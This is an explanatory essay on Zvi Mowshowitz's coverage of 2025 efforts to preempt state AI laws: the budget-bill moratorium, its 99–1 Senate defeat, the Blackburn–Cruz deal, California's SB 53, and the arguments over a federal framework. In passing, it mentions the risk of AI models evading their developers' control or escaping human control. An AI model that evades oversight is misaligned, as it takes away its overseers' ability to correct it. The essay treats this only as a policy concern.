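# Zvi Mowshowitz on federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

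## The ten-year moratorium and Mowshowitz's account of its defeat

In 2025, Republican leaders in Washington tried three times to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. The first attempt, usually called the moratorium, was a provision in that year's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The second attempt was a push to use the annual defense bill, and the third was an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December.

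Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, followed all three in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Most weeks the newsletter carries a long numbered post (*AI #117*, *AI #118* and so on) commenting on the week's AI news. The subjects range from chatbots' dating advice to chip exports, but the worry that AI systems smarter than people may lead to human extinction shapes the whole series. Mowshowitz does not think governments or companies take that danger seriously. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he used the phrase "nothing like moderate prudence", treating moderate prudence as a low bar.

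### Why states were writing the rules

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress can bar states from regulating a field, though it usually passes rules of its own when it does. By the spring of 2025 it had passed almost no rules on AI, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that Congress had not passed a significant technology regulation bill in many years. With so few federal rules, state legislatures had introduced roughly 1,000 AI bills, by a count that supporters of preemption often cited.

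Two state efforts came up repeatedly in the debate. One was Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, which covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. As passed, it required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination. It had not yet taken effect when the moratorium was proposed.

California's SB 1047, also from 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and guard against catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, a news report from the summer of 2025, describes OpenAI publicly lobbying for a moratorium on state laws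 and citing SB 1047 as a reason.

Mowshowitz had followed the SB 1047 fight closely. In June 2025, he called that debate "the height of civilized discourse" in *AI #119* and wished for opponents like Dean Ball, a policy writer who argues in detail, instead of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. A month later, he warned in *AI #123* that those who turned down SB 1047 would not get a better debate afterwards, and that the debate after a major disaster would be the worst of all.

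### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the moratorium with little notice on a Sunday night in May, inside a section about upgrading the Commerce Department's computer systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street, a free-market think tank, had suggested the idea in a 2024 paper. He modeled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. But he said he had written none of the language Congress was considering.

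That language was short and very broad. It would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The last phrase covers software that scores or sorts people, and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* listed hiring, housing and government benefits among the areas it would affect. Because the text barred enforcement rather than the passing of new laws, it would also have applied to existing laws.

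The drafters adjusted the moratorium before the floor vote. The version that passed covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, but let states keep laws that carry criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from the IAPP, a trade association for privacy professionals. The House passed the whole budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

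Mowshowitz's only comment that week was an aside about electricity in *AI #117*. Congress was cutting subsidies for new power plants while people complained that data centers lacked power. He jokingly asked why, if Congress could propose with a straight face to freeze every state law on AI, it couldn't also freeze every state law that restricts the supply of electrical power. He dislikes state regulation in general, and in *AI #123* he offered to back anyone who wanted to abolish occupational licensing for accountants and lawyers.

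In early June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, announced that she would vote against it if the moratorium was still there when it came back from the Senate. The bill had passed by one vote, so on the same turnout her switch alone would have sunk it. *AI #119* remarked drily that a party with a one-vote majority that has lost Greene "might have a problem".

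The same post discussed R Street's technical analysis of the moratorium, which Mowshowitz thought was sound even though R Street plainly had a side. He concluded that states could still make laws but would have to make worse ones, in the hope that they would also make fewer. He called that "a hell of a bet", even for someone who wants less regulation. He presumably had in mind the exemption for generally applicable laws, which cover AI along with everything else. A legislature worried about one AI product would have had to write a rule covering every product, or do nothing.

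### The Senate rewrite

In the Senate, the moratorium faced an obstacle called the Byrd rule. Most bills there need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget bills can pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are not really about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws neither raises nor spends federal money. When the provision first appeared, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation named the Byrd rule as a likely challenge in *Reconciliation Provision Would Preempt State AI Laws*.

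Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by making the ban a condition of federal funding, so that the provision nominally dealt with spending. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program is a federal fund of about 42 billion dollars that helps states extend broadband. Under the June rewrite, a state that wanted BEAD money would have to leave its AI laws unenforced.

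Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed that the revised bill still contained the original ban alongside the new condition and asked whether this was an error or a trick. Later in June, Cruz released another version, which he said affected only $500 million in new BEAD money. TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* found that it also threatened broadband money the government had already committed to states. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who opposed Cruz on the issue, said the new version forced states to choose between broadband and protecting consumers.

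This satisfied the parliamentarian. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* described the version that cleared the Byrd rule as a watered-down moratorium. That is a fair description of its form, since a state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws. But a large state would have had less reason to comply if it risked losing a share of $500 million rather than $42 billion, so how much of the ban remained depended on which figure was right.

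Mowshowitz had not expected the provision to get as far as it did. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025), he calls it an extremely aggressive move that most people thought would die under the Byrd rule. ("BBB" is the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget bill's official nickname.) He guesses that its backers meant it as "reconnaissance-in-force", a probe in strength before a later attempt. He writes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all backed the moratorium by late June, a stage of the fight he covers in *AI #122*. In *AI #123*, he cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who had noted that the American Edge Project, a group Mowshowitz understood to be essentially Meta, had spent a seven-figure sum on the campaign.

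### The Republican revolt

Opposition also came from the populist right, which few people in AI policy had been watching. Mowshowitz collected its reactions in *AI #120* under the heading "Moratorium Madness". The podcaster Joe Rogan and a guest responded "WHAT?", and Rogan added that in ten years "we have a God". Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, feared that the provision would strip local governments of their leverage over where companies put data centers. Greene objected to building "skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, by destroying federalism, and then turned to factory jobs in her district. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* show, said that people who did not share his values were bringing about the singularity.

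Mowshowitz traced the revolt to an alliance the Trump movement made in 2024 with Elon Musk and a group of technology investors, who got control of most of the party's AI policy in return. Once the election was won and Trump and Musk were quarreling in public, he argued, the populists returned to their own deep suspicion of AI, which most Americans share. He admitted that some of their objections made him like the moratorium slightly better. That is understandable in the case of Massie's complaint, since Mowshowitz wants America to build more. But he correctly predicted that the objections would matter politically regardless of their merits.

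The same post quotes a count by the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz, who listed four Republican senators opposed to the provision: Ron Johnson, Rick Scott, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Four would be enough to strike the moratorium if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted with them, for a total of 51. With only three, the vote would be tied and the amendment would fail.

*AI #120* also covered Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was the one prominent AI executive to oppose the provision. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was far too long for a technology changing this fast, and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard instead. Mowshowitz, who had already called a moratorium "an act of lunacy", found the article extremely helpful but far too mild given what Amodei believes about the danger.

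### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Pressure on the Senate grew over the last weekend of June. A group of Republican governors, 16 by Mowshowitz's count, wrote to ask for the provision's removal. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the most visible of the four, reached a compromise with Cruz.

The new text cut the ban from ten years to five. It also listed kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their own name, voice and likeness. The last item mattered to Blackburn, whose state is home to the Nashville music industry. But a surviving law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the meaning of that phrase was unclear. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, published a commentary that night. They expected the phrase to generate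 a lot of litigation, and they thought the amendment seemed to fail to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt. The journalist Garrison Lovely also wrote, in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, that the changes did not appear to do what Blackburn wanted. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing".

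Mowshowitz agreed with the lawyers that technology companies could sue over any obligation they found too heavy. "You can guess how that would have gone", he wrote, even for the child-safety laws the deal was supposed to save. He was also amused that Axios called it an "AI pause deal", because people worried about extinction had long hoped to read that phrase, but this deal paused only state regulation. The only improvement he granted was that a five-year ban might expire before humanity's fate was settled.

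For about a day the deal looked like a win for Cruz. Hashim wrote on the Monday that the AI safety movement needed to reckon with losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later Blackburn abandoned the deal, and Hashim took the claim back in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying but said the language was still not acceptable. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) reproduces her stated reason, that the provision could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" while states stood by. Grace Chong, an executive at *War Room*, gave Bannon's show much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind. Mowshowitz reported Chong's claim without vouching for it.

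Blackburn then joined Cantwell and Markey in an amendment to strike the moratorium altogether, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium*. Cruz at first thought he could keep his side united, but he could not, and he eventually voted for the amendment himself, according to a summary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who, according to Mowshowitz, was voting against every amendment on principle. The Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium the same day, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

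### Who killed it, and for what reasons

Mowshowitz was glad the moratorium was defeated but unhappy about how it happened. He thought the decisive opposition came from Republicans, many of them among Trump's most loyal supporters. He attributed their opposition to fear of big technology companies and to narrower concerns about children, privacy, copyright and artists' livelihoods, and bias against conservatives. It had "essentially nothing to do" with what he worries about most. He presumed that fear of catastrophe had played some part in the background, but apart from Rogan he had heard almost nobody voice it.

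Other accounts of the vote credit a somewhat wider group. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits state attorneys general and civil rights advocates along with Republican senators, and says they won by arguing for consumer protection and state sovereignty. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's account if the question is who changed the outcome, since Democratic votes were never in much doubt and the result depended on the Republicans who changed their position.

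Mowshowitz's claim about catastrophe is a little too strong, and his own newsletter contains evidence against it. Three weeks earlier he had quoted Greene on the rise of the machines and Bannon on the singularity. Neither argued carefully about losing control of advanced AI, and Greene's complaint soon shifted to property and jobs, but both raised the concern publicly. He also wrote that nobody on any side had raised long-term governance or offered a plan, though Amodei had offered a modest one. The claim about catastrophe holds up best in the Senate, especially for Blackburn, whose reasons were the ones he lists. Mowshowitz thought she was, as always, focusing on the wrong threats, but was right that a Congress that will not do the job should not stop the states from doing it.

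Mowshowitz did not think people who share his fears should stop talking about extinction and talk about children and country music instead, even if those arguments had defeated the moratorium. He reasoned that blocking a bill is different from passing one. Opponents of a terrible bill can honestly point to every fault it has, including faults that are not their main concern, and they need to win over only a few members of the majority. A good bill needs a coalition that wants what the bill does, so its sponsors have to say what it is for. He cited Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had recently argued for the same candor.

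A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, questioned whether this case had really taught Mowshowitz that candor passes good bills. The commenter suggested that the naive lesson is instead to load the bill with things other people want, use whatever argument is expedient, and build a giant coalition. The evidence supports the objection. Opponents of the moratorium were trying to block something, so their success cannot show how to pass anything, and Mowshowitz's advice about good bills has to rest on Soares's argument and on general political sense. But the case doesn't support the commenter's alternative either. Nobody assembled the coalition that beat the moratorium by adding sweeteners to a bill; its members already disliked the provision, each for their own reasons, and only had to vote no.

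### What the 99–1 vote measured

Mowshowitz at first came close to concluding from the lopsided count that the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected the idea of preempting state AI law. In the post as published, he explained the vote as a preference cascade, a sudden collapse of support once people see that others share their private opposition. He wrote that senators had known all along that the provision looked bad, and that they "ran for the exits" once they had political cover.

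Then he read a different explanation from Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist at the Abundance Institute who supported the moratorium. Chilson said the vote had not been a real one. Once the moratorium's backers knew they had lost, everyone agreed to vote the same way so that no one would be on record for the losing side and the party would save face. Mowshowitz often disagrees with Chilson but saw no reason to doubt this account, and he rewrote the ending of his post to reflect it. The revised post still describes a cascade, but a smaller one in which some senators broke away and the leadership then chose a show of unity over a recorded split. Mowshowitz also corrected the first version's claim that Musk had called for the provision's removal, which was a misreading, and apologized for it.

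*AI #123*, published a few days later, took much the same view, quoting another commentator, Daniel Eth. He described a substantial cascade once the count passed 50, after which the leadership pushed for 100 to disguise what the real division would have been. The post also says that the moratorium "came dangerously close to passing", which fits Eth's account better than it fits a sincere 99–1 vote. Chilson's side had a motive to make the defeat look procedural, since a staged vote discredits the idea less than a genuine one. But it is hard to explain why Cruz voted to strike a provision he had spent weeks defending unless the final vote was staged.

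The vote shows that a majority of senators was ready to drop this provision on 1 July, but it is weak evidence of how many would oppose a different one. Until the night before, the outcome had depended on Blackburn and a handful of colleagues, some of whom objected to the terms more than to the principle. Mowshowitz warned readers not to assume that week's mood would last, since the politics of AI seemed to change every few months, and he expected the moratorium's backers to try again.

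## Mowshowitz's case against preemption without federal rules

Mowshowitz's objection to the moratorium is spread across his posts, and he never wrote it out as a single argument. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass meaningful AI rules soon. If it stops the states from making rules in the meantime, the country will have no rules written for AI at all. He also thinks some rules need to be in place before the most dangerous systems arrive, so if Congress will not write them, it should let the states try.

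### The premises

Mowshowitz mostly relies on other people's judgment about Congress. In his July post on the moratorium's defeat, he cites Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, as the latest person to point out that Congress probably won't regulate AI meaningfully, and says this makes it "insane" to stop the states. He offers no forecast and no history of failed bills, but the assumption was reasonable in 2025. That November, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) saw a chance of a bargain over preemption but expected nothing to come of it, because polarization had made it harder than ever to pass laws. Early in 2026, in *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz noted that the White House still had not proposed any federal rules.

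The claim that a ban on state laws would leave no AI-specific rules is nearly true by definition. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that states could neither make nor enforce such rules for ten years, and the bill put no federal ones in their place. It is harder to say whether generally applicable law would have been enough. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration before returning to writing, thinks it probably would be for the next few years. In *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 Hyperdimensional post introducing a draft federal law, he argues that the common law, which judges develop case by case, already lets people seek redress when AI harms them.

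Mowshowitz agrees that general laws should keep applying to AI. But in March 2026 he complained that nobody had designed those laws for AI, and that they would depend on the whims of courts and agencies that did not understand what any of it meant. Lawsuits also come after the harm. That is acceptable for most products, so the argument against relying on general laws depends heavily on the claim that AI's worst risks need rules in advance.

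Mowshowitz assumed that claim in July and defended it in *AI #143* in November 2025. He argued that people can usually watch a problem develop and then fix it, but that they may not get the chance with sufficiently advanced AI. Readers who think such systems are far off or easy to control will not accept this, but they could accept a weaker claim, as Ball does. Ball thinks there is enough evidence that frontier systems can help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action", by which he means a transparency law.

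The last step in Mowshowitz's argument is the principle that a body which won't do a job shouldn't stop others from doing it. He credits this principle to Senator Blackburn and doesn't argue for it. American practice mostly supports it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in a review that Congress does not typically preempt state laws on emerging technology without a federal replacement.

But the principle is attractive only if the states would regulate AI tolerably well, and Mowshowitz often thinks they wouldn't. In *AI #143* he calls Colorado's AI law "quite terrible". He also quotes and endorses the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wants Congress to preempt state laws on algorithmic discrimination because civil rights law already covers the problem. If many state laws are bad, Congress might do some good by blocking them even if it has no better rules to replace them. Mowshowitz answers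 that Congress can block them later.

### Why Congress could wait

Mowshowitz pointed out that the moratorium bill itself showed that Congress can undo a bad state law after it passes, because the bill would have stopped the enforcement of existing laws. Some of the bill's supporters had spoken as if a bad state law would be permanent. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported that the moratorium would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable in California alone. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress step in when a state law actually threatens to cause trouble, or when it has a federal bill ready to replace state laws of a particular type.

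Mowshowitz returned to this point in *AI #143*, writing that conflicting state laws are exactly the kind of problem the American system is built to "muddle through", since people can see the trouble coming and respond to it. He acknowledged that he was applying to state laws one of the main arguments Ball and others make against regulating AI too early. In his view, the two cases differ because Congress can repair the damage from a bad state law, while nobody may be able to repair the damage from an AI system that escapes human control. He found it odd that some people worry about losing control of a state's regulations but not about losing control of minds more capable than their own.

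Ball had used the same phrase a month earlier, but with much less confidence. Ball wrote that the country could muddle through with state laws, but that whether the resulting limits on AI were wise would be "a spin of the roulette wheel".

The timing argument has a weakness that Mowshowitz doesn't address directly. The moratorium's reach over existing laws proves that Congress has the legal power to undo them, but not that it would manage to do so, and Mowshowitz's own starting point is that Congress rarely manages to do anything about AI. Four months after the Senate had declined to preempt state laws, he wrote that once preemption is on the table "you can always press that button". *AI #143* also quotes Anton Leicht, a writer who favors a deal on preemption. Leicht thought its supporters were hurrying because they had correctly seen that their last political opening was about to close.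 If he was right, waiting could have meant losing the chance to pass preemption at all.

Mowshowitz could reply that a narrow bill against a state law that was visibly doing damage would be easier to pass than a ban on all state AI laws. That seems likely, and the industry would certainly lobby for such a bill. But nobody had tried to pass one, so the timing argument gives stronger support for the claim that Congress could legally act later than for the prediction that it would.

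### A test case: publishing safety plans

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a good test of the argument. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it in a press release as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that they all compete on the same terms.

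The direct cost is low. Ball, who wants a national version, says that such a requirement is not a major burden on large developers and that most already write these documents. The New Republic reported that New York had copied the law and that Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering similar ones. These laws need not add much cost, because a company can satisfy several states by publishing one safety plan, as long as they ask for the same thing.

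Problems arise when state laws have different requirements. Utah's HB 286, a bill from early 2026, resembled SB 53 but would also have made companies file quarterly reports with Utah. Mowshowitz thought this was probably the best objection to the bill, since nobody should want companies to file 50 separate reports. He also thought that legislators often fix such problems as a bill progresses, and he criticized the White House for calling the bill unfixable. If Utah had passed it unchanged and a dozen states had copied it, Congress could then have created a single national filing and preempted the state ones, and the companies would have lost some staff time and legal fees.

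Under the moratorium, a state that took the broadband money could not have enforced a law like SB 53 until 2030 at the earliest. Safety plans would have remained voluntary, and a company could have dropped its plan whenever it became inconvenient. In this example, waiting to preempt does much less harm than preempting early.

The best objection is that compliance costs and political habits may be hard to reverse. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that a legislature's option to regulate is enough to discourage investment. Companies deciding what to build have to consider laws that no state has passed yet, and a later act of Congress cannot bring back products they never built. The commentary warns that the country is about to repeat the mistake it made with privacy regulation. Ball raised a broader worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast,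 where he said his big concern about governing AI early was locking society into a suboptimal arrangement. Once states have set up offices to collect reports and companies have hired people to write them, many people have a reason to keep the system going, whether or not it helps anyone.

This is a serious objection to a law like Colorado's, which regulates how companies design and use their products. It has much less force against SB 53, which might only make permanent a document most developers were already writing. Federal preemption also creates habits. In *AI #143*, Mowshowitz argued that once a moratorium is in place, all the leverage moves to Washington, and that updating the federal rules would then be "hugely difficult" for reasons Ball understands well. Companies that had gone five years without state rules would also have had good reason to lobby for another five.

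### Five years, ten years and the next disaster

The length of a ban matters to Mowshowitz because of when he thinks the danger may come. In *AI #123*, written the week the moratorium failed, he described a rough consensus that if AI matching human abilities does not arrive soon, progress should slow by the early 2030s, and such AI might then be a long way off. A ten-year ban would have covered that whole period, ending in 2035. The five-year version in the Blackburn–Cruz deal would have ended in 2030, before that period was over. That made it better, but he wrote that it still banned "anything that would help where it counts". None of the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated dealt with extinction, the risk that worried him.

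In the same post, Mowshowitz also addressed people who don't share that worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Congress that it had a short time to pass a sensible federal framework before an accident or misuse of AI led to a reactive and probably bad one. Another commentator, Jakob Graabak, added that the growth of nuclear power slowed tenfold after Chernobyl. Mowshowitz agreed, and in his reply to Clark he warned opponents of SB 1047 not to expect a better debate later. He added that those who passed on the debate of 2025 would like the ones in 2026 and 2027 even less, and one held right after a disaster less still. He thought that even someone who cared only about AI profits should want more regulation, to build public trust and a government that knows what it is doing. But he was uneasy about how central Clark's message was becoming for Anthropic, because it treats bad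 regulation as the main danger.

One part of the warning was wrong, because the bill that followed SB 1047 was gentler. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others, to work out what California should do instead. The result, a year later, was SB 53, which several large AI companies supported. Mowshowitz calls it so mild that David Sacks finds it potentially acceptable as a national standard.

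Events in Washington fit the warning better. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, over a vulnerability whose seriousness people disputed. Arnold and Bullock described the wider policy as an abrupt, de facto licensing regime for frontier systems. In their account, the government seems not to have anticipated the problem and reacted hastily and harshly. They called federal legislation an urgent necessity. This only partly supports Mowshowitz, because no disaster had happened. But a licensing regime improvised by the executive branch burdens a developer much more than publishing a safety plan does.

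### The preemption he would accept

Mowshowitz has no general attachment to states' rights. In *AI #143* he says it is good that states cannot have their own copyright laws, with or without AI. In *AI #117* he joked about freezing state limits on electricity supply, though he never developed this into a proposal. The joke had a serious point, which Hammond later spelled out. The state rules that hold AI back most are probably the ones that block data centers and power plants, and they usually don't mention AI. State AI laws were therefore a strange first target for people who wanted to speed up AI by overriding the states. Hammond was willing to override the states on permits for data centers and energy for national security reasons, though he also thought that states and localities clearly have the right to decide whether a data center is built in their area.

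Mowshowitz was looking for common ground with Ball well before the moratorium. In November 2024, he introduced a discussion of Ball's ideas in *AI #91* by reporting "a lot of agreement" about federal options. A year later, Ball (2025) proposed a full bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, with two permanent disclosure duties and a three-year "learning period" for the states.

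The first duty would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. The second would require companies whose language models have many monthly users to publish a model specification, a document describing how they intend the model to behave, along with any changes they make for children. Ball used separate thresholds because the two groups differ. A popular companion chatbot may have millions of users and a small research budget, while Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, has a large budget and no users.

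During the learning period, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still decide how their own agencies, schools and licensed therapists use AI, and their general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights would still apply. After three years the states would get their powers back, but the disclosure duties would stay.

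In *AI #143*, Mowshowitz discussed a shorter version of the deal, in which Ball combined child-safety rules and frontier transparency with preemption broad enough to prevent a patchwork. He did not endorse it, but his own terms were similar. With strong transparency, related federal rules and a willingness to act on what the disclosures revealed, he could see a case for a moratorium of perhaps two or three years. If something went wrong in that time, he reasoned, the executive branch would mostly have to handle the response anyway. He could not see a ten-year moratorium being acceptable.

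His doubts were mainly about enforcement. An administration could ignore the federal rules, or enforce them selectively to pressure companies it disliked, which he found far scarier at the federal level than in a state. The rules would therefore have to work without further legislation, even if the officials in charge did not want to enforce them. Republicans and AI companies would also have to be comfortable with a future President Newsom in charge of them. He did not describe a law that would meet these demanding conditions. He agreed with Hammond that rules for frontier models should be largely federal and should override state laws that do similar things, but not state laws on other subjects.

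In March 2026, the White House released a four-page outline for Congress, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*. He praised its protections against government pressure on speech and welcomed its help for infrastructure. He wanted one part of the preemption to go further and stop states from using occupational licensing to keep people from using AI. But the outline would have barred states from regulating AI development while offering no federal rules for it, not even a transparency requirement. He said he could not support even a strong version of it as written.

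Mowshowitz could imagine accepting the outline if it made an exception for state laws that address frontier risks and the resulting bill was otherwise well written. This is a smaller demand than asking for federal rules first, because Congress could preempt most state AI laws and write almost nothing to replace them, as long as SB 53 and New York's version survived. Ball supported the outline without that exception, although it left out the transparency duties that his own bill had offered in exchange for preemption.

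## The case for preemption and Mowshowitz's replies

Supporters of the moratorium mostly presented it as a pause. They argued that lawmakers should find out what AI does before writing rules for it, and that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules in the meantime. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the idea, called it a "learning period".

### The learning period

Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium for AI*, explained the idea to a House working group a month before the moratorium appeared. He wrote that Congress would ideally override state barriers to AI as part of a national policy. He doubted that it could agree on one so soon, so he proposed a temporary halt to certain new AI regulations. He argued that this would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and let officials test their predictions about AI before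 acting on them. Consumer protection law, civil rights law and the common law would deal with harms in the meantime.

Thierer had two models, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of human spaceflight. He credits this sort of restraint with the success of the American internet industry, which never had to answer to "50 different state Computer Control Commissions".

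The 1998 act is a precedent for blocking state rules without writing federal ones. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, noted in their FAQ for the R Street Institute that Congress did not replace the state taxes it blocked with a new federal tax. But the act was much narrower than the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) replied that it dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* similarly contrasts the moratorium with airline deregulation. In 1978, Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses.

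The House text also differed from Thierer's proposal, which would have paused new rules at the federal, state and local levels. The House text would have bound only states and localities, and it would have blocked laws they had already passed. Neither of the moratoriums Thierer used as models was brief. Congress made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause now runs until 2028. Both are reasons to doubt that the AI moratorium would have ended after ten years.

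Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025) that early laws go wrong because companies can exaggerate a new technology's benefits and dangers without anyone checking. Some companies use the resulting fear to lobby for laws that hurt their open-source competitors, and regulators only come to understand the technology better later. Ng thought the state proposals would do more harm than good. He compared SB 1047 to making a hammer's manufacturer liable for what a buyer does with it. He also objected to New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for the largest AI developers, and to an early draft of a Texas law. But he conceded that a ten-year moratorium might have been too long, and suggested a two-year moratorium on only the worst proposals.

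Ng's examples partly weaken his case for a moratorium. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Ng says Texas legislators cut their bill back as they came to understand AI better. Neither state needed a moratorium to stop or narrow its bill. The journalist Gideon Lichfield wrote in *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* that it was hard to think of a better way to learn than running 50 experiments at once.

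A learning period would not necessarily bring Ng and Mowshowitz closer together either. Ng wants laws to govern applications, such as pornographic deepfakes, and leave the underlying technology alone. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that people worried about advanced AI want roughly the opposite, because they warn against regulating particular uses and want protection against the uncertainty of building such systems at all. A learning period might show which uses cause harm today, but it could not settle a disagreement about future systems.

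AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) preferred a five-year moratorium to a ten-year one, arguing that five years would give Congress enough time to study AI and write a good law. It also argued that state laws let Congress avoid hard decisions, because members can point to the states and say the system is working. Without that excuse, the paper argued, members would feel more pressure to act.

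History suggests that the threat of many state laws gives an industry a reason to want a federal one, and that a moratorium would remove that reason. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how carmakers fought California's first limits on vehicle emissions in the 1960s, and asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. Food manufacturers similarly went to Congress when states took up nutrition labeling in the late 1980s. By March 2026, some supporters of preemption had stopped asking for a moratorium without federal rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework.

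Thierer and others also argued that the United States could not risk state regulation while competing with China. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that released the moratorium, said the country would not be competitive if it regulated like Europe or California. Mowshowitz also worries about losing ground to China, but he blames other policies. In *AI #123*, he wrote that chip export controls were holding back DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. In *AI #132 Part 2*, he accused the administration of sabotaging wind and solar power while China's lead in energy production grew.

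He could be right about chips and electricity and still be wrong about state laws, since the country could be making mistakes on all three. But the argument from China works only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter, which depends on what the laws require.

### How large is the patchwork?

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, noted that the thousand bills had arrived in a little over four months, or almost eight a day. They acknowledged that not all would pass and that some were sensible, such as bills to study how state agencies use AI, but wrote that most would regulate AI before any harm had occurred. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told a Senate committee that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, and asked for one light federal framework. The next year, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for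 Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) counted more than 800 bills by 20 March, in 44 states and Washington, D.C.

In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the 2025 bills and found that about 40% did not really seem to be about AI. Of the rest, about 90% put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some even helped the industry. About 80% of proposed state bills never become law. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier AI development.

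If 40% of 1,000 bills are not about AI, 600 are left. Removing 90% of those leaves 60 that put requirements on developers. Adler's figure of 40 is lower because it covers only frontier development, and it is his judgment, not a further calculation. If one in five of those 40 bills passes, that makes eight laws a year. Mowshowitz himself gave the figure of eight laws a year when he discussed Adler's review in *AI #123*, whereas Frazier and Thierer had counted almost eight bills a day.

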